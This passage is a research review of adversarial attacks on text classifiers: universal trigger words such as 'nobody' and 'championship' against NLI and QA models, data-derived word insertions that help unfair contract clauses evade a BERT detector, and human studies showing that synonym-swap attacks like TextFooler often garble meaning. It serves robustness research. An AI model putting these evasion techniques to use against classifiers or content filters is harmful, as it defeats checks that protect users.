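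The search starts from a filler word such as "the", averages the gradient over a batch of texts, and uses the gradient token swap to choose a better word, repeating this until the trigger stops improving. For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues put one word in front of each hypothesis. They searched with two models, ESIM and the Decomposable Attention model (DA), and kept a third, DA-ELMo, out of the search. These are the accuracies on the test set:

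| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.5% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8% | 0.06% | 0.8% |
| Neutral | none | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

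With "nobody" in front, DA classified 99.43% of the entailment pairs as contradictions. DA-ELMo, which was left out of the search, did just as badly on those pairs. One would expect such good transfer if the weakness comes from the shared training data, although the two models also share most of their design. TextFooler's examples transferred less well, since a convolutional network correctly classified most of the IMDB reviews that had fooled BERT.

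Wallace and colleagues then ranked all the words in SNLI by PMI. All ten contradiction triggers they list are in the top 3%, with "nobody" at the top. Eight of the ten neutral triggers are in the top 2%. The match is much looser for entailment, where only five of ten are in the top 5% and "conspicuous" is at the 22nd percentile.

Entailment is also the label that triggers mostly failed to produce. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the models rely on a different shortcut for it, high word overlap between premise and hypothesis, which a fixed trigger can't increase. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measured this shortcut in a version of BERT trained on MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI with more genres. The model's accuracy was 12.9% on non-entailed pairs from HANS, a test set in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but 82.5%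 on non-entailed MultiNLI pairs with more than 80% overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions such as passive sentences, which are rare in MultiNLI, so part of the model's failure on HANS may have little to do with overlap.

A match between triggers and PMI could still be a side effect of something else. In a stronger test, Wallace and colleagues took words with high PMI for contradiction from the training data, without a gradient search, and put them in front of entailment hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell from 89.5% to 2.26% with "no", 1.45% with "tv" and 3.77% with "naked". So word counts alone were enough to predict which words would make the model fail.

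Researchers can also recover the triggers from the model without the data. In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) generated artificial inputs that a trained model would assign to a class with high confidence, and searched for triggers on those instead of on real pairs. They found "nobody" again, along with "no" and "mars". When they generated only hypotheses, without premises, the resulting triggers ("monkeys", "zebras", "cats") worked about as well, each reducing ESIM's accuracy on the attacked class from 91% to below 1%. Singla and colleagues conclude that models represent their classes by dataset artefacts. This seems a bit strong, because the words in their artificial SNLI inputs had an average PMI percentile of only 68 to 71, compared with 50 for random words.

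The evidence from sentiment analysis is weaker. Wallace and colleagues attacked an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which is built from the same film-review sentences as MR. They banned sentiment words from the triggers, because adding "amazing" to a negative review would make the attack too easy. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews reduced accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%, and putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative ones reduced it from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers worked better, with accuracy on positive reviews falling to 46% after one word and 13% after ten. Wallace and colleagues compared triggers with training statistics only for SNLI and question answering, so they did not test whether "comedy" worked because reviewers were kinder to comedies. On the sentiment results alone, the effect of "zoning" could come from an artefact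 of the data or a quirk of the model.

### Does "nobody" change the right answer?

The main example, "nobody", is awkward evidence for this view because it is a negation. If the premise is that two dogs are running through a field, "There are animals outdoors" is entailed. "Nobody there are animals outdoors" is ungrammatical, but a reader who had to label it might well take it as a clumsy denial and choose contradiction. The model's switch to contradiction would then be reasonable. The same goes for "no", and perhaps for "naked" if the premise mentions clothes.

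Work on fact-checking gives this objection some support. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a search for triggers that make a model misjudge whether evidence supports a claim. Eight of the 18 best triggers were negation words such as "nothing", "nobody" and "nowhere". One of them reduced the model's F1 score to 0.014, but it also reversed the meaning of the claims. When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, it found weaker triggers.

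The objection is weaker for "championship". Adding that word to the front of the hypothesis raised the share of entailment pairs that DA labelled neutral from 8.58% to 98.40%. "Championship there are animals outdoors" is just as ungrammatical, but it doesn't deny anything, and most readers would probably ignore the extra word. For most captions, it is a stretch to argue that the word hints at a championship the premise never mentions, which would make neutral defensible. That argument is more reasonable for two other triggers, "sad" and "scared", which can describe the person named by the next word. The objection is probably weakest for "tv", which left DA with 1.45% accuracy, because it is hard to see how adding that word could stop a hypothesis from following from its premise.

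All of this depends on guesses about how people would label the altered pairs, because Wallace and colleagues report no human judgements of them. Even so, a model that labels almost every pair "neutral" when "championship" is added is hard to defend. A few hundred human labels would show how many of the "nobody" cases are real errors.

### Triggers for question answering

Wallace and colleagues also found a case that word statistics don't explain well, in SQuAD, a dataset where the model answers questions about a paragraph by selecting a span of it. This is not text classification, but the attack is the same. The attacker puts a short trigger in front of the paragraph, and the trigger contains the answer the attacker wants, such as "new york" for every "where" question. The attack succeeds only if the model selects exactly that answer.

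If the model had only learned which words tend to surround answers, surrounding "new york" with those words should fool it. Wallace and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each question type and the words within four tokens of the correct answers, built 20 random triggers per type from the ten highest-scoring words, and kept the best. The table shows success rates against BiDAF, the model they used for the search.

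| Question | Target answer alone | With high-PMI words | With gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

High-PMI words helped attacks on "who" questions but had almost no effect on the other question types. Some words in the gradient-based triggers have high PMI, and "because" is the top word before answers to "why" questions. But one "who" trigger contains "how", which never occurs shortly before the answer to a "who" question. Word order also matters. When Wallace and colleagues shuffled the words around the target in a "why" trigger, average success fell from 31.6% to 1.7%.

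They did find another kind of shortcut. They cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?". The triggers then worked every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96% of the time for "why". The model seems to select something of the right type in a suitable setting and to give too little weight to the rest of the question. A list of suspicious words wouldn't reveal this shortcut. So the failure of PMI here is evidence against explaining every trigger by single-word counts, but weaker evidence against the idea that models learn shortcuts.

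### Competency problems

"Sleeping" and "cat" look like obvious flukes of data collection, but it is less obvious what makes a correlation illegitimate in general. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a radical answer. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. They define a competency problem as one in which no single feature carries any information about the label, so that with two labels

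p(y | x_i) = 0.5 for every i,

where x_i = 1 means that word i is present. The information must all lie in how words combine. Their example is "amazing", which appears mostly in favourable film reviews. A competent reader knows that it can also appear after a negation or in a sarcastic remark, and wouldn't decide on the basis of that word alone.

Real datasets don't look like this, and Gardner and colleagues model the difference as biased sampling. Imagine someone who draws texts from an ideal source in which every word is evenly split between the labels. Whenever a text has word i and the label y = 0, the person throws it away with probability r_i and draws again. Of the drawn texts that contain the word, half have y = 1 and all of those survive. The other half have y = 0, and a fraction 1 − r_i of those survive. The share with y = 1 in the finished dataset is therefore

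p(y = 1 | x_i) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − r_i)) = 1 / (2 − r_i).

With r_i = 0 this is 0.5, with r_i = 0.5 it is 0.67, and with r_i = 1 the word appears with only one label. The model only has to produce the same kind of skew as real writing habits. It doesn't describe how people actually write captions, and Gardner and colleagues don't claim that it does.

Collecting more data does not remove the skew, which depends on r_i and not on the size of the dataset. If the word appears n times, its observed share has mean p = 1/(2 − r_i) and variance p(1 − p)/n = (1 − r_i)/((2 − r_i)² n). (The paper prints this with the fraction squared once more, apparently by mistake, which gives 1/(16n) at r_i = 0 instead of the 1/(4n) of a fair coin.) A larger n reduces the variance without changing the mean.

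It also makes small biases detectable. To test whether a word is skewed, Gardner and colleagues compare its observed share p̂ with 0.5, and call the word an artefact if

p̂ > ½ + z / (2√n),

where z sets how strict the test is. For SNLI they used a significance level of 0.01, divided by 28,000 because they were testing that many words, which corresponds to a z of about 5. With two labels, a word that appears 100 times must then reach a share of 0.5 + 5/20 = 0.75. A word that appears 10,000 times needs only 0.5 + 5/200 = 0.525. Suppose the annotators' bias is mild, with r_i = 0.1, so that the true share is 1/1.9 = 0.526. The test would almost never notice this in 100 occurrences, but would notice it more often than not in 10,000. (SNLI has three labels, so the baseline there is a third, and a word with 10,000 occurrences needs a share of about 0.357.)

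By this standard SNLI is full of artefacts, many more than PMI would pick out. The words with the strongest evidence for neutral are "for" and "to", which fits the habit of adding a purpose, and the strongest for entailment is "there". A word can be statistically certain to be an artefact and still be a very weak clue to the label, so it matters whether models use such words. Gardner and colleagues trained ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, on SNLI and then fed it single words. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the strongest evidence of skew with the 50 with the weakest. ALBERT gave the label a higher average probability for the strong group, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. On RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, the difference for entailment with a related model was 2.2 points.

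These effects are modest, much smaller than the effect of "nobody". Gardner and colleagues also admit that a single word is a very unnatural input, and that a model may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

### Is "amazing" a shortcut?

Many people will resist the idea that "amazing" is a spurious clue to a favourable review. Gardner and colleagues grant that using it is sensible if the goal is just to classify reviews accurately, but they object to treating the resulting accuracy as evidence of understanding.

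Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that their definition groups together two different kinds of correlation. In a dataset where reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in "the pizza was amazing" correlate with positive labels. Changing "pizza" to "movie" leaves the sentiment the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. Other reviewers could easily dislike pizza, but they are unlikely to use "amazing" as an insult. A model that relies on "pizza" will therefore fail when the reviewers change, while one that relies on "amazing" should keep working nearly everywhere.

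Eisenstein also shows that a dataset would have to be odd to meet the competency condition. In his toy grammar, a favourable review says that something was great or that it wasn't disappointing, and an unfavourable one says that it was disappointing or that it wasn't great. Half of the favourable reviews would have to say "wasn't disappointing", and half of the unfavourable ones "wasn't great", for neither the adjective nor the negation to carry any information. People don't write like that, and annotator bias isn't needed to explain why.

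Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, extend the definition from single words to phrases. Their argument can be illustrated with four training texts: "very good" (positive), "very bad" (negative), "not good" (negative) and "not bad" (positive). Every word is evenly split between the labels, so the dataset passes the test. But a model could memorise the pairs, and would then probably call "not very good" positive. If single words are spurious because context can override them, so are word pairs and longer phrases, until there is nothing left to learn from. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that readers need default assumptions because most texts leave a lot unsaid. Knowing English includes assuming that "amazing" is praise until something suggests otherwise.

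Joshi, Pan and He offer a more useful distinction. A feature is necessary for a label to the extent that changing the feature would change the label, and sufficient to the extent that adding it to a text with a different label would produce the label. They write the probability of sufficiency as

PS = p( Y(X_i = x_i) = y | X_i ≠ x_i, Y ≠ y ),

where Y(X_i = x_i) is what the right label would be if the text contained the feature. The director's name in a film review is neither necessary nor sufficient for a positive label. A "not" in an NLI hypothesis is often necessary for a contradiction, since removing it changes the answer, but it is rarely sufficient. Joshi and colleagues say that a good model should ignore the director and should pay attention to "not", without relying on it alone.

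Testing a trigger means adding a word to texts that lack it and counting how often the model's answer becomes y. This is the same measurement, made on the model instead of on the correct labels. Adding "championship" should change the correct label to neutral in close to 0% of cases, but it changes DA's answer to neutral in about 98%. That gap is a much better sign of a shortcut than a correlation in the training data is. Comparing the two figures also allows for the possibility that a word like "amazing" is good evidence but the model overuses it.

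Telling the two kinds of feature apart requires knowledge of the task, as Eisenstein stresses, and counts don't provide that knowledge. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of this work. The model reads unlabelled training texts and proposes surface patterns that are not logically necessary for the task, each with a true-or-false test that a program can run on any text.

### Attacking contracts with words from the training data

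If shortcuts come from the data, someone with the training data but no access to the model should be able to attack it. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022), in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, tried this on a classifier that flags unfair clauses in online terms of service. A company that wants to keep a harsh clause would have a reason to evade such a tool. The dataset had 20,417 clauses from 100 contracts, and legal experts judged about a tenth of the clauses unfair. The classifier, a version of BERT pretrained on legal text, flagged 80.1% of the unfair clauses in the test set.

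Xu and colleagues inserted the eight words most associated with fair clauses into each unfair clause. When they ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), the eight included "berlin", "android", "organiser" and others that are probably quite rare in contracts, and the classifier still flagged about 76% of the unfair clauses. The attack worked better when they used local mutual information, which weights PMI by how often the word and the label occur together and so favours common words. The inserted words were then "information", "payment", "must", "provide", "person", "license", "rights" and "please", and the classifier flagged around 60% of the unfair clauses.

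The data alone were enough for an attack, but not a very good one. With access to the model's gradients, Xu and colleagues reduced the share to 12.8% with eight tokens at the start of the clause, and to 58.4% with three words, "witness should testify". Those three words did about as much damage as the eight from the training data. They didn't check whether the gradient-based triggers were also associated with fair clauses in the training set, so it is unclear how much of the extra damage came from learned associations. They also don't report a test with eight random words. The weak result for the PMI list suggests that interrupting a clause with unrelated words does little by itself, though one list is a weak control.

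## The view that most adversarial examples are faulty inputs

Unlike most people who blame fragile models or flawed data, a third group of researchers doesn't think the altered texts are fair tests. They argue that attacks reach success rates of 80% or 90% largely by making bad substitutions, and that a classifier that gets the resulting text "wrong" hasn't shown much of a weakness.

### What readers thought of the edits

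Morris and colleagues examined two attacks whose creators said they preserved meaning. They ran TextFooler against BERT on MR, IMDB and Yelp, and the Genetic attack against an LSTM on IMDB. Both attacks swap words for supposed synonyms, but the Genetic attack uses a genetic algorithm to find better combinations of swaps. People rated whether the changes preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the Genetic attack's averaged 2.70. Morris and colleagues think an attack should average at least 4, which corresponds to "agree". An average of 3.28 is close to "not sure", though it could come from a mixture of good edits and terrible ones.

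One of the terrible adversarial examples is an edited version of a positive film review, in which "riveting" became "baffling" and "romantic ride" became "sappy motorbike". "Baffling" isn't close in meaning to "riveting", "sappy" means roughly "romantic" but without the approval, and the ride in the review wasn't on a motorbike. BERT's switch to negative was sensible, but the attack's success rate counts it as a mistake.

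The grammar was often poor too. Morris and colleagues ran the texts through LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker. It found more errors in the altered text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's examples and 32% of the Genetic attack's. Many were errors that people rarely make. Across 3,115 examples, the checker found 123 wrong verb forms such as "want to knew", compared with 2 in the originals.

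Morris and colleagues also showed people a shuffled mix of real MR sentences and TextFooler's versions, and asked which ones a computer had altered. The judges were right 69.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Someone could get the same score by recognising about 38% of the sentences correctly and guessing the rest. So the edits were noticeable, but the judges missed many of them.

### From single swaps to whole texts

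In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) make the strongest claim of this kind, that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning. They ran the attacks TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK, PWWS and BAE against BERT on AG News and short Yelp reviews. PWWS takes its replacement words from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. BAE has BERT propose the replacements but requires a high sentence similarity score.

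Hauser and colleagues asked people to judge word swaps rather than whole texts. For each attack, they collected 100 pairs of an original word and its replacement, and showed every pair to ten crowdworkers. They then showed each of 100 swaps to five workers in an 11-word window of context, with the changed word highlighted. The workers rated their agreement that the change preserved the meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 5 ("somewhat agree") to 7 ("strongly agree"), and the researchers averaged the ratings for each swap.

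| Attack | Average rating, words alone | Average rating, in context | Rated above 5 in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 2.27 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE did worst despite its strict sentence similarity rule. It uses BERT to propose words that fit the gap, and "bad" fits "the food was ___" as well as "good" does. Many workers in a trial run made the same mistake, agreeing that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, so Hauser and colleagues added a note explaining that fitting the same context isn't enough.

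To get from swaps to whole texts, they count an adversarial example as valid only if every swap in it is valid. Let v be the share of single swaps that are valid, and p(i) the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. If the swaps are independent of each other, an example with i swaps is valid with probability vⁱ, and the overall share of valid examples is

p(valid) = Σ p(i) · vⁱ.

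For TextFooler, v is 0.24, so an example with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. With two swaps the chance is 0.24² = 5.8%, and with three it is 0.24³ = 1.4%. TextFooler usually makes more than three swaps. On AG News it replaced about 24% of the words in texts averaging 44 words, or around ten swaps. Overall, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful examples are valid, slightly fewer for PWWS, under 2% for BERT-ATTACK and about 1% for BAE.

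The 4% figure depends heavily on v, which was estimated from only 100 swaps. The true share could easily be 16% or 32%, which would make the chance for two swaps 2.6% or 10%.

The assumption that swaps are independent is a bigger problem. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that each swap affects the next, but argue that their estimate is probably too high. One of their reasons is that TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and BAE pick the most similar replacement available once a swap is enough to flip the label, so the last swap tends to be milder than the others. This does leave the earlier swaps worse than average in an example with many swaps. But when an example has only one swap, that swap is the last, so its chance of being valid should be higher than 24%. Most of the 4% has to come from examples with one or two swaps, because those with three or more can't add much more than one percentage point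 between them. (In a larger set of TextFooler examples, 26% of those from Yelp and 11% of those from AG News changed only one or two words.) The mildness of the last swap may therefore make the estimate too low.

Their other reason is an untested assumption that people would be less likely to accept a text with several changes, even if each change were acceptable alone. The opposite also seems possible, because the whole story often lets a reader work out what one odd word was supposed to be, which an 11-word fragment doesn't.

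Valid swaps may also cluster, because some texts are full of words with close synonyms and others are full of names and technical terms. In the extreme case, where the swaps in a text are either all valid or all invalid, 24% of TextFooler's examples would be valid however many words it changed. The drop from 24% to 4% therefore comes mostly from the multiplication. But even 24% is low, and most of TextFooler's examples probably contain at least one swap that readers would reject.

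### Why the candidate lists fail

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, found that PWWS can make bad swaps because it puts the synonyms for every sense of a word into one list. Their example is a film review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet lists "commend" as a synonym for "recommend" in the sense of expressing a good opinion, and "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms in the sense of pushing for something. PWWS can therefore produce "I highly urge it".

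Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word replacements in 4,140 adversarial examples that PWWS had generated from AG News stories. Only 20.2% of the replacements were synonyms for the sense that the original word had in its sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms for some other sense. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb. An automatic tool assigned the senses, and such tools make mistakes, particularly when a dictionary divides a word into many similar senses, so some of the 75.4% are probably acceptable. It would take many mistakes, though, to overturn the finding that most of these replacements matched the wrong sense.

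TextFooler looks for words with similar vectors instead of using WordNet. For each word that TextFooler had changed in AG News, Chiang and Lee took the 30 nearest neighbours in the same set of vectors. On average, the 30 contained 0.22 synonyms with the right sense, so at least 78% of the lists had none. There were also 1.01 synonyms with the wrong sense and 1.55 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27.22 words were neither synonyms nor antonyms. Lists proposed by BERT were worse, with 0.08 or 0.14 synonyms with the right sense, depending on whether Chiang and Lee hid the original word from BERT.

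They treat nearly all of the 27 other words as invalid without having people rate them, which seems too harsh. Hauser and colleagues' workers scored 22% of TextFooler's word pairs above 5, even without any context. That is about 30 times the share of right-sense synonyms in the lists. TextFooler's filters may pick out the better candidates, but people must also accept some near-synonyms that WordNet doesn't list.

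The filters can't do much about the rest, according to further tests by Chiang and Lee.

- **Word similarity** is good at removing antonyms and random words. It is poor at telling a synonym of the right sense from one of the wrong sense, scoring 0.627 on a measure where a perfect filter gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. Other forms of the original word tend to score higher than real synonyms, so a stricter threshold favours "recommends" over "commend".
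- **Sentence similarity** barely reacts to a few changed words. Even after Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words with random common ones, the score stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, and many attacks accept anything over 0.85 or less. Replacing words with antonyms gave about the same scores as replacing them with synonyms.
- **Grammar checking** misses a lot. Chiang and Lee deliberately put an average of 4.37 verbs per text into the wrong form, and LanguageTool reported 0.97 errors. The error counts that Morris and colleagues got from the same tool are therefore probably too low.

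TextFooler's filters were also looser than they appear. Jin et al. give a minimum word similarity of 0.7, but Morris et al. and Hauser et al. both report 0.5 for the attack. Hauser et al. also confirm that its sentence similarity check compares each new version of the text with the previous version, not the original.

Good word swaps may still be possible. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) describes an attack in which a language model chooses the replacements, and both people and GPT-4 rated its examples well above those of earlier attacks. But newer attacks aren't always better. Fazla and colleagues' 2025 attack on misinformation filters kept the meaning in only 7% of the texts their judges read.

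### Why the attackers' own judges were kinder

All of this is hard to reconcile with what Jin and colleagues reported. Their judges gave TextFooler's MR sentences an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues' judges gave its MR sentences 3.37 on a 1-to-5 scale, which is equivalent to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Part of the gap may come from the texts. Jin and colleagues took their MR examples from an attack on an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues attacked BERT, which usually takes more word swaps to fool. The two studies also asked different questions. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, ambiguous or dissimilar, while Morris and colleagues asked whether the change preserved the meaning. Morris and colleagues object to the first question because two sentences can be similar and mean different things. "The food was good" and "the food was bad"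 share three words out of four, and someone could reasonably call them similar, but not say that the change preserved the meaning.

It also matters whether the judges can see what changed. Hauser and colleagues think it is critical to show the changed passages, because someone comparing two long documents that differ in a few words is unlikely to go through the details and will tend to call them similar. That seems right for finding bad swaps, but highlighting one word in a short fragment encourages people to look for a difference, and it hides the rest of the text, which might have made the difference unimportant. Their method probably makes the examples look somewhat worse than they would to an ordinary reader, just as asking judges about similarity makes them look better.

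The attackers' studies were also small. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, list 15 attacks and the human evaluation, if any, that came with each. Three attacks had none, and most of the others had between two and six judges. TextBugger, with 297, was the main exception. Small studies with favourable results have continued to appear. In *PromptRobust* (2023), a study of altered prompts for large language models, five volunteers found at least 85% of the prompts acceptable.

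### Keeping the meaning and keeping the label

Suppose the critics are right and most word swaps change the meaning. It doesn't follow that the classifier's new answer is correct. "I highly urge it" is a strange sentence and doesn't mean quite what the reviewer meant, but it is still a favourable review. A model that calls it negative has made a mistake. Preserving the meaning and preserving the right label are different things, and all four combinations are possible:

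| | Right label stays the same | Right label changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | "film" → "films" in a review | "why" → "wherefore", when the task is to date the English |
| **Meaning changes** | "recommend" → "urge" in a review | "riveting" → "baffling" in a review |

This is the main reply to the critics, and it is especially strong for topic classification. An edit turns a sports story into a business story only if it changes what the story is about. Replacing a few verbs with poor synonyms makes a football story read badly, but the story is usually still about football. Chiang and Lee's main analysis uses the topic dataset AG News, and half of Hauser and colleagues' data comes from it, so much of the evidence for bad swaps comes from the task where they are least likely to change the correct label. The reply is weaker for NLI, where replacing "kid" with "girl" can change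 the correct label.

Chiang and Lee would answer that a garbled text isn't a reasonable input, so a mistake on it is weak evidence of a model's vulnerability. But if a reader can still see that the story is about football, the reader can do something the model couldn't. I think it is better to judge a classifier by asking what label people give the altered text.

Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Elephant in the Room*, measured exactly this. They attacked an LSTM trained on short Yelp reviews and showed crowdworkers only the altered text, with three choices: positive, negative or "cannot tell". They compared TextFooler with a version of HotFlip that swaps whole words and with TYC, an attack that shifts word vectors and looks up the nearest real words. These are the results at the stronger of two attack settings, where the attacks had cut the LSTM's accuracy to between 70% and 80%:

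| Texts | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 86% | 6% | 7% |
| TextFooler | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| HotFlip | 57% | 27% | 15% |
| TYC | 33% | 33% | 34% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks "cheat" by flipping the sentiment of the review. That is fair for TYC, since workers gave the expected label to no more than half of its texts, but exaggerated for TextFooler. Most of TextFooler's texts kept their sentiment, and workers also failed to give the expected label to about one in seven of the unaltered reviews. Each row for an attack is based on just 50 texts, so the 69% could be off by 13 points either way. Xu and colleagues also say that attacks become more effective by preserving sentiment less often, but HotFlip's texts kept their sentiment more often at the stronger setting (57%) than at the weaker one (44%).

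Dyrmishi and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 378 participants, nine word-swapping attacks and short reviews from IMDB, MR and Yelp. Participants gave the right label to 88.78% of the original texts and 71.86% of the altered ones. The paper describes the other 28.14% of altered texts as examples that people would put in a different class. But participants also mislabelled 11.22% of the originals, so the edits account for only about 17 of those 28 percentage points.

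Results varied widely between attacks. For BAE and CLARE, another attack that uses a masked language model, participants chose the right label only 55.4% of the time, which is close to guessing. For TextFooler they were right 85.9% of the time, which isn't significantly different from the result for the original texts. Yet they rated how well TextFooler preserved meaning at just 2.47 on a scale from 1 to 4, between "somehow" and "almost", and thought a computer had altered 61.5% of its texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. So TextFooler's edits are often clumsy and inaccurate, as the critics say, but on sentiment they mostly don't change the correct label. A low rating for meaning is therefore a poor guide to how many of an attack's successes are real errors by the model.

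Clumsiness can still limit the practical threat. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that fake news and phishing emails have to convince a person after they get past the filter, and that awkward text will fail to do so. But this doesn't make the filter's answer correct.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) write in *Adversarial GLUE*, a benchmark built from 14 kinds of attack, that around 90% of the examples that attacks generate either change the meaning or mislead human annotators, but their own breakdown doesn't support this. They removed 60% to 80% of the examples automatically because the examples failed to fool two other models or changed more than 15% of the words, and neither of these makes a text faulty. Of the examples that remained, they dropped 30% to 40% because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and 20% to 30% because the majority chose a new label. Annotators often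 disagree about unaltered texts too, so the 20% to 30% is the clearest measure of how often an attack makes the original label wrong.

Misspellings did best in their comparison. On sentiment, before any filtering, annotators' agreement was 0.50 for TextBugger's examples and 0.20 for TextFooler's, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The argument that adversarial examples are faulty inputs applies mostly to word swaps and is much weaker for typos that every reader can correct.

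## Do attacks still succeed when the edit preserves meaning?

If most word swaps are faulty, a natural next step is to forbid the faulty ones and attack again. When Morris and colleagues did this in 2020, attacks on BERT succeeded far less often. How much less often depends on how strictly one defines a good swap, and on whether an edit must preserve a text's whole meaning or only its correct label.

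### A stricter TextFooler

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search procedure but tightened its filters, using human judgements to choose the limits. They first showed crowdworkers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other would generally preserve a sentence's meaning. They grouped the answers by the pairs' word similarity and set the minimum at 0.90. They then ran the attack with five different minimums for sentence similarity, from 0.95 to 0.99. For each setting, they took 100 examples and asked ten people per example whether they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average answer at 0.98 was "agree", so they chose that minimum. They also rejected any swap that LanguageTool flagged as a new grammatical error.

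The new attack, TFAdjusted, produced better texts. Its average ratings for preserving meaning were 4.06 on IMDB, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on MR, where 4 means "agree". But it succeeded much less often against BERT. The last three rows of the table give the results when Morris and colleagues removed one of the three new limits.

| Attack | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% |
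| TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| TFAdjusted without the sentence limit | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| TFAdjusted without the word limit | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 69.8% |

The word-similarity limit matters most. Without it, the attack on IMDB succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler, even though the sentence-similarity limit of 0.98 still applied. IMDB reviews are long, so a few bad word substitutions probably barely change the vector for the whole text. The grammar check made almost no difference to the success rate.

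TextFooler's search is greedy, so a better search might have found examples that it missed. Morris and colleagues tested this on MR by combining the strict limits with the search from the Genetic attack. Success rose only from 10.6% to 12.0%, although the number of queries per sentence rose from 27 to 4,432. Few other adversarial examples seem to exist within these limits.

"Skip the films" is one of the examples that survived. Another changed "clever bits" to "clever traits" in a lukewarm film review, which changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive. BERT had been only 60.8% confident in its original prediction. Mild edits plausibly work mostly on texts like this, where the model was nearly undecided, but Morris and colleagues don't report whether they do.

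### A similarity check that drifts

TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text with the previous one, so the text can drift from the original. Hauser and colleagues found that much of TextFooler's success depended on this flaw.

The program accepts a swap if the cosine between the sentence vectors before and after it is at least 0.878, which corresponds to an angle of at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. If two swaps each turn the vector by that much in the same direction, the cosine with the original sentence falls to 0.54. After three such swaps it is 0.07, which is almost no similarity. Real swaps rarely turn the vector that far, but the check doesn't limit their combined effect.

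The minimum word similarity was also lower than the 0.7 that Jin and colleagues give. According to a comment in the code of TextAttack, a Python library that reimplements many published attacks, TextFooler's released code and some test results show that the real value is 0.5. Another comment says that the released code leaves out a step that divides an angle by π. This mistake made the sentence check stricter, because the intended formula would have allowed angles of up to 90 degrees. TextAttack's version also skips the sentence check for texts of fewer than 15 words, and MR's sentences average only about 20 words.

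Hauser and colleagues changed the check so that it always used the original text, then tried different limits against BERT. The Yelp reviews they used all had fewer than 80 words.

| Minimum word similarity | Minimum sentence similarity | Success on AG News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the previous version | 85% | 90% |
| 0.5 | none | 89% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0.88, against the original | 25% | 49% |
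| 0.7 | 0.85, against the original | 23% | 43% |
| 0.7 | 0.90, against the original | 12% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.90, against the original | 8% | 11% |

TextFooler's sentence check was nearly useless as written, because removing it raised the success rate by only a few points. Correcting the comparison, with the numerical limits unchanged, reduced success by 60 points on AG News and 41 on Yelp. The rows with a word limit of 0.7 are closest to the attack that Jin and colleagues describe in prose. An attack that followed their description would probably have fooled BERT on 12% to 23% of the AG News stories and 25% to 43% of the Yelp reviews, which is still a real weakness but a much smaller one.

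A modest limit on word similarity also lowers the success rates of attacks designed without one. When Hauser and colleagues required a word similarity of at least 0.5, BERT-ATTACK's success rate fell from 79% to 21% on AG News and from 93% to 50% on Yelp. BAE's fell from 14% and 32%, respectively, to below 1% on both.

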